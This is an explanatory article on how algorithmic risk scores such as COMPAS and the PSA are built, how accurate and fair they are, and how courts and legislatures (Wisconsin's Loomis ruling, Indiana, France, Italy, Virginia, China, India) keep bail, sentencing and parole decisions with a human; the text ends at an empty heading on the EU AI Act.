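# Can algorithmic risk scores inform legal decisions without making them, and who is responsible?

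## What is a risk score, and where does it enter a legal decision?

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to do a particular thing, such as miss a court hearing, commit a new offence or default on a debt. Software computes it from recorded facts about that person. Judges see risk scores when they set bail and sometimes when they pass sentence, parole boards see them when they decide whether to release a prisoner, and public agencies use them to choose which benefit claims to check for fraud. Over a million American defendants a year receive a score between arrest and trial, according to Pollanen's *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026). In Catalonia, where prisons use a tool called RisCanvi, the law requires a risk assessment before anyone's definitive release, according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026).

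Most legal systems allow a score to inform such a decision but require a person to make it. How the rule works in practice depends on what that person receives and what happens if she sets the score aside.

The question of responsibility involves four parties. The developer is the company, agency or foundation that built the tool. The deploying body is the court, agency or firm that puts it into use. The decision-maker is the judge, board or official with legal authority to decide the case. The fourth party is the person scored, who usually had no say in building the tool, putting it into use or deciding the case.

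Two American tools, COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), dominate the literature. COMPAS is made by Northpointe, a company now called Equivant. According to *Risk Assessment*, a journalistic guide from The Appeal, it began as case-management software for corrections departments and later spread to sentencing. It has 22 scales, each reported as a decile from 1 to 10, and courts mostly use the ones for recidivism (reoffending) and violent recidivism. The company keeps much of its method secret, which became an issue when Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant, challenged his sentence. The PSA comes from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation that publishes the formula. States including Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use it before trial.

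### How developers build a tool

The developer first chooses an outcome that past records contain, often rearrest within two years, and then collects old cases in which that outcome is known. For the PSA, Arnold Ventures assembled 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions in 2013. Only about half were usable, according to the *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness* from APPR, the initiative that helps courts adopt the tool. In the others, the data were incomplete or the person had stayed in jail. Somebody in jail cannot skip a hearing or pick up a new charge on the street, so developers can build a pretrial tool only from the cases of people whom judges released.

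Next, the developer fits the weights. A standard method is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of facts into a probability between 0 and 1. The computer tries different weights until the probabilities match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. Facts that often go with rearrest get large weights, and facts that make little difference get weights near zero. The developer can then round the weights to whole points. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on scores in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that the PSA's weights seem to have come from this process.

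The last step is to divide the total into bands. The PSA uses nine facts, including age at arrest, pending charges, earlier convictions and earlier missed hearings. It uses four of them to score the risk of failure to appear in court, seven for the risk of any new arrest, and five for the risk of a new violent arrest. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, the software converts the first two totals to scales from 1 to 6 and the violence total to a flag that is either present or absent. The PSA does not use race, ethnicity or geography, according to its formula sheet, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016). Under APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022), courts may not combine the three results and must show the person's answer for every factor.

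Most of these tools are not artificial intelligence in the current sense of the phrase, although people often call them that. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most tools in use rely on classical statistics. They could identify only one that uses advanced machine learning, a system at the Pennsylvania parole board that combines many decision trees. Machine learning works best with rich data such as images or text, whereas a criminal record contains only a few relevant facts, and in simulations the newer methods have not reliably outperformed the older ones. Anyone with the PSA's tables could calculate a score by hand, although the tool's terms prohibit courts from doing so, to avoid errors. Even COMPAS looks from the outside like a weighted sum, and its workings are obscure more for commercial reasons than technical ones.

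### Defendant A

The following table is an invented example. Suppose a county uses it to score everyone the police arrest, with a maximum of six points.

| Fact on the record | Points |
|---|---|
| Under 23 at arrest | 1 |
| Another charge pending | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
| Missed a hearing in the past two years | 2 |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | 1 |

Defendant A is 21, has a pending charge and one earlier conviction, missed a hearing last spring, and has never served a sentence. These facts add up to a score of 5. In the county's records, police rearrested 35 of every 100 past defendants with that score before their cases ended.

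The county then needs a threshold, the score at which a person moves into another category. If it sets "high risk" at 5 points, A is high risk. If it later raises the threshold to 6, perhaps because the jail is full, A becomes moderate risk, even though A's history is the same and the record still shows that 35 in 100 of the earlier defendants were rearrested.

No statistical method can determine where to set the threshold. A low threshold labels more harmless people as dangerous, and a high one misses more of the people who will go on to offend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice normative rather than empirical, which seems right, since it means deciding how many needless detentions to accept to prevent one crime. The words and numbers on the bands can also mislead. American federal courts use a pretrial tool with five levels. The Appeal reports that fewer than 20% of the people at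 level 5 face a new charge while on release, though a reader might take that level to mean near-certain trouble.

A's file therefore contains four things that are easy to confuse. The prediction is 35 in 100, and the category is "high risk". The recommendation is the action that a rule attaches to that category, such as "hold until a hearing". The decision is what the judge orders. Different people produce each one. The prediction comes from the developer's data, while the recommendation is usually local policy. Before adopting the PSA, a court system must draw up a grid that matches scores to conditions of release, which APPR calls a Release Conditions Matrix, so two counties using the same software can recommend opposite actions for the same defendant.

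The judge's decision depends on more than the prediction. She may know facts that are not in any database, and she may be influenced by things that should not matter, such as a defendant's manner or her own fatigue. In sentencing, she must also consider what the offender deserves and what might deter others, questions that even a perfect forecast of how the offender will behave would not answer.

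### How good the predictions are

Researchers most often grade a tool by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not, with ties counting as half. (The systematic review *Machine learning for violence prediction* (2025) defines it the same way for violent and non-violent people.) Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an earlier review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. For nine sentencing tools, AUCs ranged from 0.42, which is worse than chance, to 0.82. In studies of more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75. A typical tool therefore orders about two pairs in three correctly, so its scores are informative, but only modestly.

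AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people. If the true rearrest rate at every score fell by half, so that A's 35 in 100 was really 17 or 18, A would still rank above the same people and the AUC could stay the same. Checking the tool's calibration would expose the mistake. In a well-calibrated tool, about 35% of the people given a 35% chance of rearrest are rearrested. A judge who relies on the number needs calibration more than a good AUC, but very few validation studies report it.

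When an outcome is rare, most of the people a tool flags can be false alarms, a problem that is the subject of Pollanen's paper. In most American jurisdictions, police rearrest 20 to 30% of released defendants for something, but only 2 to 5% for a violent felony. If 30 of 1,000 released defendants will face a violent charge, a violence flag that catches 40% of them identifies 12 people. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 970, that adds 97 people. Only 12 of the 109 people flagged, or about one in nine, will face a violent charge. These rates are close to those of COMPAS, an existing tool. In data from Broward County, Florida, its violence label caught 39.6% of those whom police later rearrested for violence and wrongly flagged 9.2% of the rest, a ratio of 4.3, compared with 4 in the example.

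For the flag to be right even half the time, that ratio would have to equal the odds against the outcome, here 97 to 3, or about 32. Pollanen estimates that current tools reach between 2 and 6. These rates all come from released defendants, and the people in jail may be more dangerous, but Pollanen points out that doubling the base rate (how common the outcome is) to 6% would still require a ratio of about 16. The arithmetic is sound, but the estimate of 2 to 6 is less certain because it relies on one county's data and on inferences from published AUCs. Still, it would have to be far too low for current tools to reach the required ratio. The problem is much milder for an outcome as common as the one in A's file.

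### Rearrest and reoffending

A's 35 in 100 is a count of arrests, and an arrest is an imperfect sign of a crime. Victims in the United States reported only about half of violent victimizations to the police in 2024, and 24% of rapes and sexual assaults, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* (2025). Of the crimes known to police in 2025, agencies cleared 47.4% of the violent ones and 17.4% of the property ones, either by arrest or by what the FBI calls exceptional means, according to its *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). Most offenses never lead to an arrest, and police also arrest people who have done nothing.

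Police are more likely to miss some offenders than others, so scores based on arrests can rank people wrongly as well as understate their risk. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) studied about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states and found that the chance of arrest varied widely with the place and the type of offence. For robbery and assault, police arrested White offenders at higher rates than Black offenders, largely because arrest rates were lower in jurisdictions with larger shares of Black offenders. Earlier research suggests the opposite pattern for drug and traffic offences. Two people equally likely to reoffend may therefore have quite different chances of rearrest, and no single correction would fix this.

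Police records also supply many of the inputs. Pollanen works through a hypothetical case in which two groups are equally likely to commit violence, but the police watch one more closely, so its harmless members collect more marks on their records. The same flag is right 64% of the time in the lightly policed group and 11% of the time in the other. These figures follow from the assumptions of the example, but the same effect is plausible wherever a tool counts old charges.

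Dyevre and Shahvaroughi place more trust in studies of missed hearings, which courts record themselves regardless of what the police do. Even in these studies, it would be wrong to read the label as meaning flight, because people also miss court when they forget, are homeless, or have no one to look after a child.

### Fairness between groups

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants in Broward County who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their White counterparts to have had a high COMPAS score. Northpointe answered that a high score meant about the same rearrest rate for both groups. Both were right, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why they had to be. Let *p* be a group's base rate, PPV the share of "high risk" labels that prove correct, FPR the share of non-reoffenders who get the label, and FNR the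 share of reoffenders who escape it. By definition,

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

In the Broward data, *p* was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. Suppose the label is right 60% of the time in both groups and misses 35% of reoffenders in both. The formula then gives a false positive rate of 45% for Black defendants and 28% for White defendants. This can happen without anyone putting prejudice into the software. As long as base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a label that means the same thing in both groups must have unequal error rates. Other researchers proved a similar conflict for calibrated scores rather than labels. The average score cannot match across the groups both among people who never reoffend and among those who do.

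The impossibility is narrower than people sometimes suggest. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a procedure that gives each defendant a calibrated probability and, separately, a high or low label with equal error rates across groups, and applies it successfully to the Broward scores. The formula still applies, so "high risk" then corresponds to a different rearrest rate in each group.

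In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) reject a premise shared by both sides of the debate, that fairness constraints make risk scores less accurate. That accuracy is measured by rearrest. If racial disparities in policing distort arrest records, a constraint that makes a score worse at predicting arrests might make it better at predicting crimes. This is a good argument against treating the loss of accuracy as proven, but it does not establish that accuracy improves, since, as they acknowledge, there are no reliable data on who commits crimes.

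### A ladder of influence

How much any of this matters to A depends on the weight that the law gives the score, and here practice varies enormously.

In its weakest role, a risk score is background information. The judge finds it in a file with the police report and the lawyers' submissions, and no rule specifies how she must use it. In the Loomis case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the risk assessment tool COMPAS on roughly this basis, as one piece of information among many.

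Some reports include a recommendation as well as a score, as is normally the case with the PSA. Staff enter the facts, the software computes the scores, and the report includes suggested release conditions from the local matrix. According to APPR's guide, judges "remain free to make any decision they deem appropriate", provided that the law permits it.

A presumption is a legal rule that sets the outcome unless the judge finds a reason against it. Kentucky has one for pretrial release. *Section 431.066*, in Justia's online copy of the state's statutes, requires the court to consider the pretrial risk assessment. If the defendant poses a low risk, the court "shall order" release on an unsecured bond or on the defendant's own promise to return. The duty depends on the defendant's risk rather than the score, so a judge could still decide that a person with a low score is dangerous, but she would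 have to base that finding on something other than the tool's assessment.

A binding trigger removes that opening. The score, perhaps with a few other listed facts, settles the outcome and a person carries it out. Kentucky also has a trigger of this kind. Court employees called pretrial specialists assess people within 24 hours of arrest, and those who meet set criteria go home without seeing a judge, under a protocol that the state's Supreme Court authorised, as the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services* explains. The charge and the score determine who qualifies. "We're able to release without contacting a judge," a pretrial official named Blair said in Arnold Ventures' *Emptier Jails and Quicker Release*, an account of how the state widened the scheme during the Covid pandemic. The trigger can only lead to release. Kentucky Pretrial Services told state legislators in a briefing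 that everyone who fails the criteria goes before a judge.

Full automation is at the top, where software gathers the facts, computes the score and issues the outcome without anyone acting. A would then stay in jail because a total came to 5. Some courts already automate part of this process with PSA software that pulls most of the answers from databases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that in practice a human adjudicator always makes the final decision. That is true of detention in Kentucky, but it is true of release under the protocol only if the specialist counts as an adjudicator, which depends on whether she may refuse to release an eligible person.

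## May a judge use a risk score when sentencing?

A risk score can inform only part of a sentence, because a forecast cannot determine what an offender deserves. In the leading American case, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use risk scores at sentencing, but on conditions that are harder to apply than they look.

### The sentence in La Crosse

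In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected to a drive-by shooting in which they believed he was the driver. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and said he had driven the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three charges but had them "read in", so the judge could still consider them when sentencing him for the two he admitted.

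The judge then ordered a presentence report, which included a COMPAS assessment. Loomis scored high on all three scales: pretrial risk, general recidivism and violent recidivism. The report also cautioned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender should go to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless urged the judge to count them among the "factors in determining the appropriate sentence".

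Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision, and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He imposed two consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison and five years of supervision afterwards. The maximum for both charges was seventeen and a half years in prison.

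Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment, and that the judge could not know whether it compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Judge Horne refused. He said he had used the score to corroborate what he already thought, and that without it the sentence "would have been exactly the same".

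### Secrecy, group data and gender

On appeal, Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure.

Loomis first argued that using the score violated his right, which all defendants in Wisconsin have, to a sentence based on accurate information. He said he could not show that his score was wrong because Northpointe treats the way COMPAS weighs its factors as a trade secret. The court answered that he had seen the same report as the judge, including a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how many times police had arrested him (12). The court said he could correct any false answer and argue that other facts made the score misleading.

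This deals with only half of the objection, because a defendant who checks every answer still cannot find out whether the formula gives one of them far too much weight. The court conceded that Loomis could not examine the calculation, that Wisconsin had not yet tested COMPAS on its own population, and that studies from other states disagreed about the tool's accuracy. It responded by making sure that judges knew about these doubts.

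Loomis also claimed a right to an individualised sentence, whereas a score describes a group of people who resemble the defendant. Wisconsin's corrections department gives the example of a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision, who will score medium or high for violence even if he has never been violent. The court agreed that a sentence would raise due process problems if such a score were its determinative factor. But it thought that weighing a score with other evidence made a sentence more individual, because the judge had more complete information. The department expects its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases, and the court expected judges to use similar discretion.

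Loomis's last objection was that COMPAS takes gender into account. Because of the secrecy, the two sides could not agree on how. Loomis believed the tool counted being male as a risk factor, while the State said it compared each offender with others of the same gender. The court held that either method improved accuracy, since men reoffend more often than women on average. Loomis cited a 1976 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21, despite statistics about young men's drinking. That case concerned equal protection, but Loomis had made only a due process claim, so the Wisconsin court left open whether a tool that uses gender violates equal protection.

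### What the court allowed

The court upheld the sentence. It said that a judge may treat a COMPAS score as one relevant factor when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and what conditions to set for probation and supervision. She may not use the score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether supervision in the community would be safe. She must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

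Any presentence report that includes a COMPAS score must list these limits, along with five warnings:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores come from group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
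- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Users must keep checking and adjusting such tools as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court wanted the list updated as new evidence came in.

The permitted and forbidden uses overlap. The alternative to supervising Loomis in the community was prison, so when Horne asked whether probation would be safe, he was also deciding whether to imprison him. A judge may use the score to help answer the first question, but the score may not determine the second. These rules are consistent only if "determine" means "settle", so that a judge may weigh the score in favour of prison as long as it does not decide the matter. The court seems to have read them this way, since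 it cleared Horne on the ground that the score "was not determinative". Its reasoning about the length of a sentence is stricter, calling a risk tool "a poor fit" because length should also reflect blame and deterrence.

### Considering and relying

In *State v. Loomis*, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but objected to the wording. The court of appeals had asked whether due process prohibits judges from "relying" on COMPAS, and the majority opinion sometimes used "rely" and "consider" as if they meant the same thing. Citing a dictionary, Roggensack defined "rely" as to depend on something and "consider" as to observe or weigh it. She wrote that a judge may consider a score, but that "[r]eliance would violate due process protections." According to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, the other six justices supported the majority opinion. The distinction is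 therefore one justice's explanation of the holding, although the majority drew a similar line by barring judges from treating a score as determinative.

Horne said he would have passed the same sentence without the score, but he may still have considered it. Suppose a judge chooses prison whenever she puts the chance of reoffending on probation above 50%. If the other evidence brings her estimate to 70% and a high score raises it to 80%, she chooses prison with or without the score. But a low score might have brought her estimate down to 45%, and then she would have chosen probation. She considered the score, because it could have changed her decision. Horne compared the high score with no score at all, and the judgment contains nothing about what he would have done with a low one.

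Suppose the other evidence leaves the same judge at 45%, and the high score lifts her to 55%. She gives the score exactly as much weight as before, but this time the defendant goes to prison because of it. If that counts as reliance, judges may consider scores only when they make no difference. If it doesn't, a defendant can go to prison because of a score that the judge has only "considered". Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing* describes the same paradox, that a tool is pointless if it never changes a sentence but still raises the due process question if it can.

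A rule about the judge's reasoning can preserve the distinction between informing a sentence and deciding it. She must have other reasons that could support the sentence and be willing to depart from the score. This requirement is sensible, but a score could still decide a close case, where an inaccurate score does the most damage.

An appeal court would also struggle to tell how much a judge had relied on the score, because it has only the transcript and whatever the judge says later. In Wisconsin the defendant must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor. The court concluded that Horne gave COMPAS "little or no weight", although he had brought it up twice and listed it among his reasons for refusing probation. It relied heavily on the account he gave later, while the sentence was being challenged.

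Horne may well have been right that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He had given other reasons for it, and Loomis's lawyer acknowledged that he would not have challenged the same sentence if Horne had not mentioned COMPAS. But a judge can be sincere and still misjudge a score's influence. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green cites evidence that people often defer to automated advice, and change how they make decisions, without realising it.

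Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who joined the majority, would have required judges to explain on the record a tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses whenever they considered it at sentencing. This would give appeal courts more to review, but it assumes that judges understand the tool. Abrahamson wrote that her own court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and that "Few answers were available." Northpointe had asked to file a brief about it, and the court had refused without giving a reason.

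### Indiana's more welcoming rule

Six years earlier, the Indiana Supreme Court had been much more enthusiastic about risk scores in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010). Malenchik pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. His presentence report put him in the "High Risk/Needs" category, with a score of 41 on the LSI-R, a risk questionnaire that covers criminal history, work, family, companions and attitudes. Another test, the SASSI, indicated a high probability of substance dependence. The judge referred to both results twice and sentenced him to six years, two of them suspended.

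Malenchik argued that the judge had treated the scores as an aggravating circumstance, meaning a fact that justifies a harsher sentence. The court held that scores are neither aggravating nor mitigating circumstances and are not intended to determine the total length of a sentence. Judges may use them to decide how the offender serves the sentence, such as whether to suspend part of the term, what conditions to attach to probation, or which treatment to order. The court said judges "if possible should" consider them. It rejected a lower court's view in *Rhodes v. State* that standardised scoring undercuts a judge's duty to craft an individual sentence.

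On the same day, the Indiana Supreme Court applied its rule in *J.S. v. State* (2010), where a man convicted of child molesting complained that the trial judge had not counted his relatively low LSI-R score in his favour. The justices found no error in the judge's decision to disregard the score, according to the Indiana courts' weekly digest, Case Clips (2010).

Indiana's distinction between the length of a sentence and how an offender serves it protects defendants less than it might seem to. A defendant sentenced to six years with two suspended faces up to four years in prison. If the judge suspends four years instead, the defendant faces up to two. The sentence is six years in both cases, but a score that influences the suspension also influences how long the defendant is locked up.

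Malenchik's case also shows that a transcript may not show how a judge used a score. The court reporter transcribed the crucial remarks without punctuation. The judge might have said that the risk of reoffending was "quite high according to the LSIR and the SASSI". Or he might have ended the sentence after "quite high" and then said that the tests showed what the court needed to do for Malenchik. The scores were evidence of danger on the first reading and a guide to treatment on the second. The justices admitted that they did not know which the judge meant, but they affirmed the sentence because he had given plenty of other reasons, including Malenchik's criminal record and his being on probation at the time of the offence.

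### The case for imperfect evidence

The best defence of both rulings is that judges weigh imperfect evidence every day, including letters from relatives, reports from probation officers and their own impressions of whether an offender is sorry. Nobody can see exactly how a probation officer weighs the facts, either. The ordinary rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing in Wisconsin and mostly do not in Indiana, which says this gives the judge the widest range of relevant information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court also quoted its own earlier warning about judgments of human nature that "seem to be intuitively correct at the moment". Without a score, a judge may have little but her own intuition for estimating risk, and nobody has tested its accuracy.

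John Surbeck, a trial judge in Indiana, made a similar case in The Indiana Lawyer's *Judgment by algorithm*. He saw scores as additional information that deserved no special weight. He admitted that judges would be tempted to reduce a judgment to a number, but he trusted his colleagues to resist. In the same article, the state's prosecutors' council and its public defenders' council both worried that judges would follow the number instead of using their own discretion. David Powell, who ran the prosecutors' council, pointed out that Indiana's newer tool ignores the nature of the crime, so someone charged with a heinous first offence might count as low risk.

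Surbeck's argument is a good reason to let judges see risk scores, but a weaker reason to expect judges to give the scores the right weight. A judge who reads a letter from the defendant's mother knows why it might be biased and has some idea how much to discount it, but she has no similar guide for a COMPAS score. This is the *Harvard Law Review* comment's main criticism of the Wisconsin warnings. A judge learns from them that studies have "raised questions" about minority offenders, but not which studies or how large the disparities are, and she cannot examine the formula herself.

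The comment adds that judges face pressure to trust the tools, because prominent legal bodies endorse them and some states require them. A risk score can also act as an anchor, pulling later estimates towards it even when the evidence behind it is weak. The comment suggests that courts exclude tools with secret methods, or limit the use of risk assessments until more research is available. Excluding secret tools would answer Loomis's complaint about accuracy, since a defendant could challenge a published formula much as he would challenge a witness's reasoning, but it would not stop the score from acting as an anchor.

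### Testing the Wisconsin warnings

The Wisconsin court expected its warnings to help judges decide how much weight a score deserved. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested this expectation in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*. They recruited 878 Americans with jury experience and used fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The participants estimated the likelihood of reoffending, reported their confidence and decided whether to grant bail.

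According to Max Planck Law's summary of the study, the warnings affected participants' estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also didn't get better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. The bail decisions may have stayed the same because an estimate can move from, say, 60% to 55% without crossing the point at which a person refuses bail.

The results stayed essentially the same when the researchers rewrote the warnings in plain language and told participants how inaccurate the machine's predictions were. Showing participants the prediction before they made any decision also made essentially no difference, nor did using a set of cases with more violent crime.

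Feedback and a reward for correct answers had a small effect, barely distinguishable from chance. When the researchers combined them with strong graphical warnings, the effect became clearer, and participants followed the machine's advice less often. But they followed it less when it was closer to the truth. People can't tell from a general warning which scores are wrong, so it is not surprising that participants failed to single out the bad advice, but this does not explain why they rejected more of the good.

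The participants in the experiment were lay people deciding about bail, not judges passing sentence. A judge who sees the same warnings in hundreds of reports might learn to use them well, or might stop reading them. The experiment is still the most direct evidence on the court's remedy, and it gives little reason to think that the warnings change outcomes. In La Crosse, Horne cited the scores when he ruled out probation, even though his copy of the report already said that nobody should use them to determine whether an offender goes to prison.

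### Loomis in other courts

Loomis took his case to the US Supreme Court, where Wisconsin argued that lower courts should consider the question further first, since Indiana was the only other state to have ruled on it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, which neither endorsed the Wisconsin ruling nor set a national rule. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools* (2025) notes that *Loomis* binds the trial courts and the court of appeals in Wisconsin. Courts in other states are free to disagree with the ruling.

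It is still a standard reference, though. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses it alongside *Malenchik* and *Rhodes*. Later Indiana appeal decisions quote *Malenchik* on how judges should treat scores, as the case list on vLex's *J.S. v. State* page shows.

Iowa's court of appeals took a much stricter position, holding that a trial judge had abused his discretion by considering risk tools at all, because no statute or administrative rule specifically authorised them (Iowa Courts, *State of Iowa v. Sean David Gordon*, 2018). The state's Supreme Court vacated that decision in December 2018 without deciding whether the tools were constitutional. In *Gordon* and a companion case, *Guise*, it held that a defendant could not raise the due process argument for the first time on appeal (Iowa Supreme Court, 2018). A defence lawyer in Iowa who wants a ruling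 on due process therefore has to object before the trial judge.

John Walls, a defendant in Kansas, did win, on the narrower ground of disclosure. Brookings reports that he asked to see his LSI-R results before sentencing and received only a cover page with his general scores. The trial court then put him on a strict form of probation generally meant for people at moderate or higher risk. The Kansas Court of Appeals vacated the sentence because Walls, unlike Loomis, had not been able to read the answers behind his scores and so could not challenge their accuracy.

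## Which laws keep the decision with a person?

In Wisconsin, judges had to derive their rule from a general guarantee of due process. Legislatures and court authorities elsewhere have written rules specifically for automated tools. Nearly all of these rules keep the decision with a person, but some would allow that person to add very little to the score. France sets a stricter limit on its courts, and draft rules in India would keep risk scores out of court. In Louisiana, however, the law lets a score stop the parole board from releasing someone.

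### France and Italy

France has had a rule for courts since 1978, now in article 47 of its data-protection act. A court decision that involves assessing someone's conduct may not be based (*pour fondement*) on automated processing of personal data meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. The article's next paragraph covers decisions in general and bans only those whose *sole* basis (*seul fondement*) is automated processing, with some exceptions. The absence of "sole" from the rule for courts therefore looks deliberate.

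That one-word difference could have changed the outcome for Eric Loomis. A ban on using a score as the sole basis for a decision would not have helped him, because Judge Horne named the risk assessment tools among several reasons for refusing probation. Under the French wording, Loomis could have argued that his sentence was unlawful because the score was one of its bases. A French judge might still see such a score in the file, but she could not rely on it in her reasons. The French rule is therefore at or below the bottom rung of the ladder of influence, where a score is background information.

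The weak point in the French rule is the word "personality". The LSI-R, which covers attitudes and companions, clearly evaluates personality. The PSA counts things like pending charges and missed hearings, which a prosecutor could argue are a record of conduct rather than personality. That argument seems weak, because the PSA counts them to predict how the person will behave, but the wording allows it.

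Article 15 of Law 132/2025, Italy's general statute on AI, governs the use of AI in courts. Every decision on the meaning and application of the law, on the facts and evidence, and on what order to make is "always reserved" to the judge. The justice ministry regulates the use of AI for organising court services and for administrative work.

Article 15 reserves the decision to the judge, but does not settle what she may take into account. An Italian judge who reads a recommendation, agrees with it and signs the order has still made the decision herself. The rule would matter more if Parliament or a ministry tried to tell judges what a score proves. The article also reserves the assessment of facts to the judge, so a regulation that made a high score conclusive proof of danger would conflict with it. Article 15 therefore seems to permit recommendations but not scores that bind the judge. It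 is less clear whether it permits a presumption, because the judge would still make the order, but someone else would have told her what to conclude from the score unless she found a reason against it.

### Virginia drops "solely"

Virginia's statute shows how much a late change of wording can matter. Delegate Cliff Hayes introduced the bill, HB 1642, to prevent "over-reliance" on tools that he considered often biased and lacking in transparency, according to WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025). The text that the legislature first passed, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to amend the Code of Virginia* (2025), barred anyone from making decisions from pretrial release to parole "solely on the basis of a recommendation or prediction" from an AI tool. An earlier version of the bill also allowed a tool's results to be used "in informing a final decision" made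 by a human.

The governor then proposed amendments, and the legislators accepted them. The law took effect on 1 July 2025, according to BillSponsor's *Virginia House Bill 1642* (2025). The final text, the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), no longer contains the word "solely". It requires the judge or other official charged with the decision to make it, and it prohibits any decision made "without the involvement of a human decision-maker".

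A magistrate who reads only the risk score in each bail file and signs the corresponding order would have violated the first version of the law, because nothing except a prediction supported her orders. She would probably comply with the final version, because she is the official charged with the decision and was involved in it. A defendant could argue that "made by" must mean more than signing, but the statute contains no test for how much more.

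Losing the ban on sole reliance matters less than it first appears, because the magistrate could have satisfied it by adding "and the seriousness of the charge" to every order. But the ban did at least concern her reasons, which a defendant could have asked about. The final version requires only that a person be involved, so it rules out full automation and perhaps nothing short of that. If Virginia let court staff release people whose scores met set criteria, as Kentucky has done, the law might still be satisfied, because a member of staff would be involved each time.

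The statute also preserves "any challenge or objection permitted by law" to the use of a tool's output, but this gives defendants no new ground for objecting. It defines AI tools broadly, covering any "machine-based system or algorithm" that analyses data and produces recommendations or predictions. The definition includes software that only adds up points, like the PSA's.

### China and India

In December 2022, the Supreme People's Court of China issued an opinion on AI that guides the country's lower courts. Under the opinion, AI may not replace judges in deciding cases, however far the technology advances, and its output may serve only as a reference. Judges may choose whether to use a tool and may stop using it at any time. The opinion also makes the person who decides a case ultimately responsible for the decision, which the French, Italian and Virginian rules do not cover.

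A judge may consult a "reference" and reject it, so the opinion allows background information and recommendations. But it also encourages courts to develop software that gives early warning when a judgment deviates from the usual pattern. If such a warning reaches a judge's supervisors, the judge could have to explain rejecting the software's suggestion but not following it. Even without a rule saying so, the suggestion would then work much like a presumption.

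India's proposal is the strictest of the five. On 3 June 2026, the Supreme Court of India's notice *Seeking views/suggestions of all stakeholders and the general public* (2026) opened a consultation on draft regulations for AI in courts. In late November, the Hindi newspaper Jagran still described them as a draft.

One of the draft's general rules resembles Virginia's first version. No court may reach an outcome "through Algorithmic Decision-Making alone or solely on the basis of AI-generated information", and the human judge must be "the determinative authority", according to The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026). That rule alone would let a judge weigh a risk score with other evidence, roughly as *Loomis* does. But the draft also specifically prohibits risk scoring, which covers AI predictions that someone will reoffend, flee or miss a hearing, according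 to a summary by the industry body DSCI. The blogger rawveg (2026), in *Fifty-Seven Million Cases*, quotes a clause that stops any authority from relaxing the ban.

If the court adopts the draft unchanged, courts in India will not be able to use a risk score, not even as background. The ban's reach would still depend heavily on what counts as AI. A clerk could calculate the same score as the banned software from a printed points table, and a definition limited to AI might not cover that.

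### The EU's AI Act

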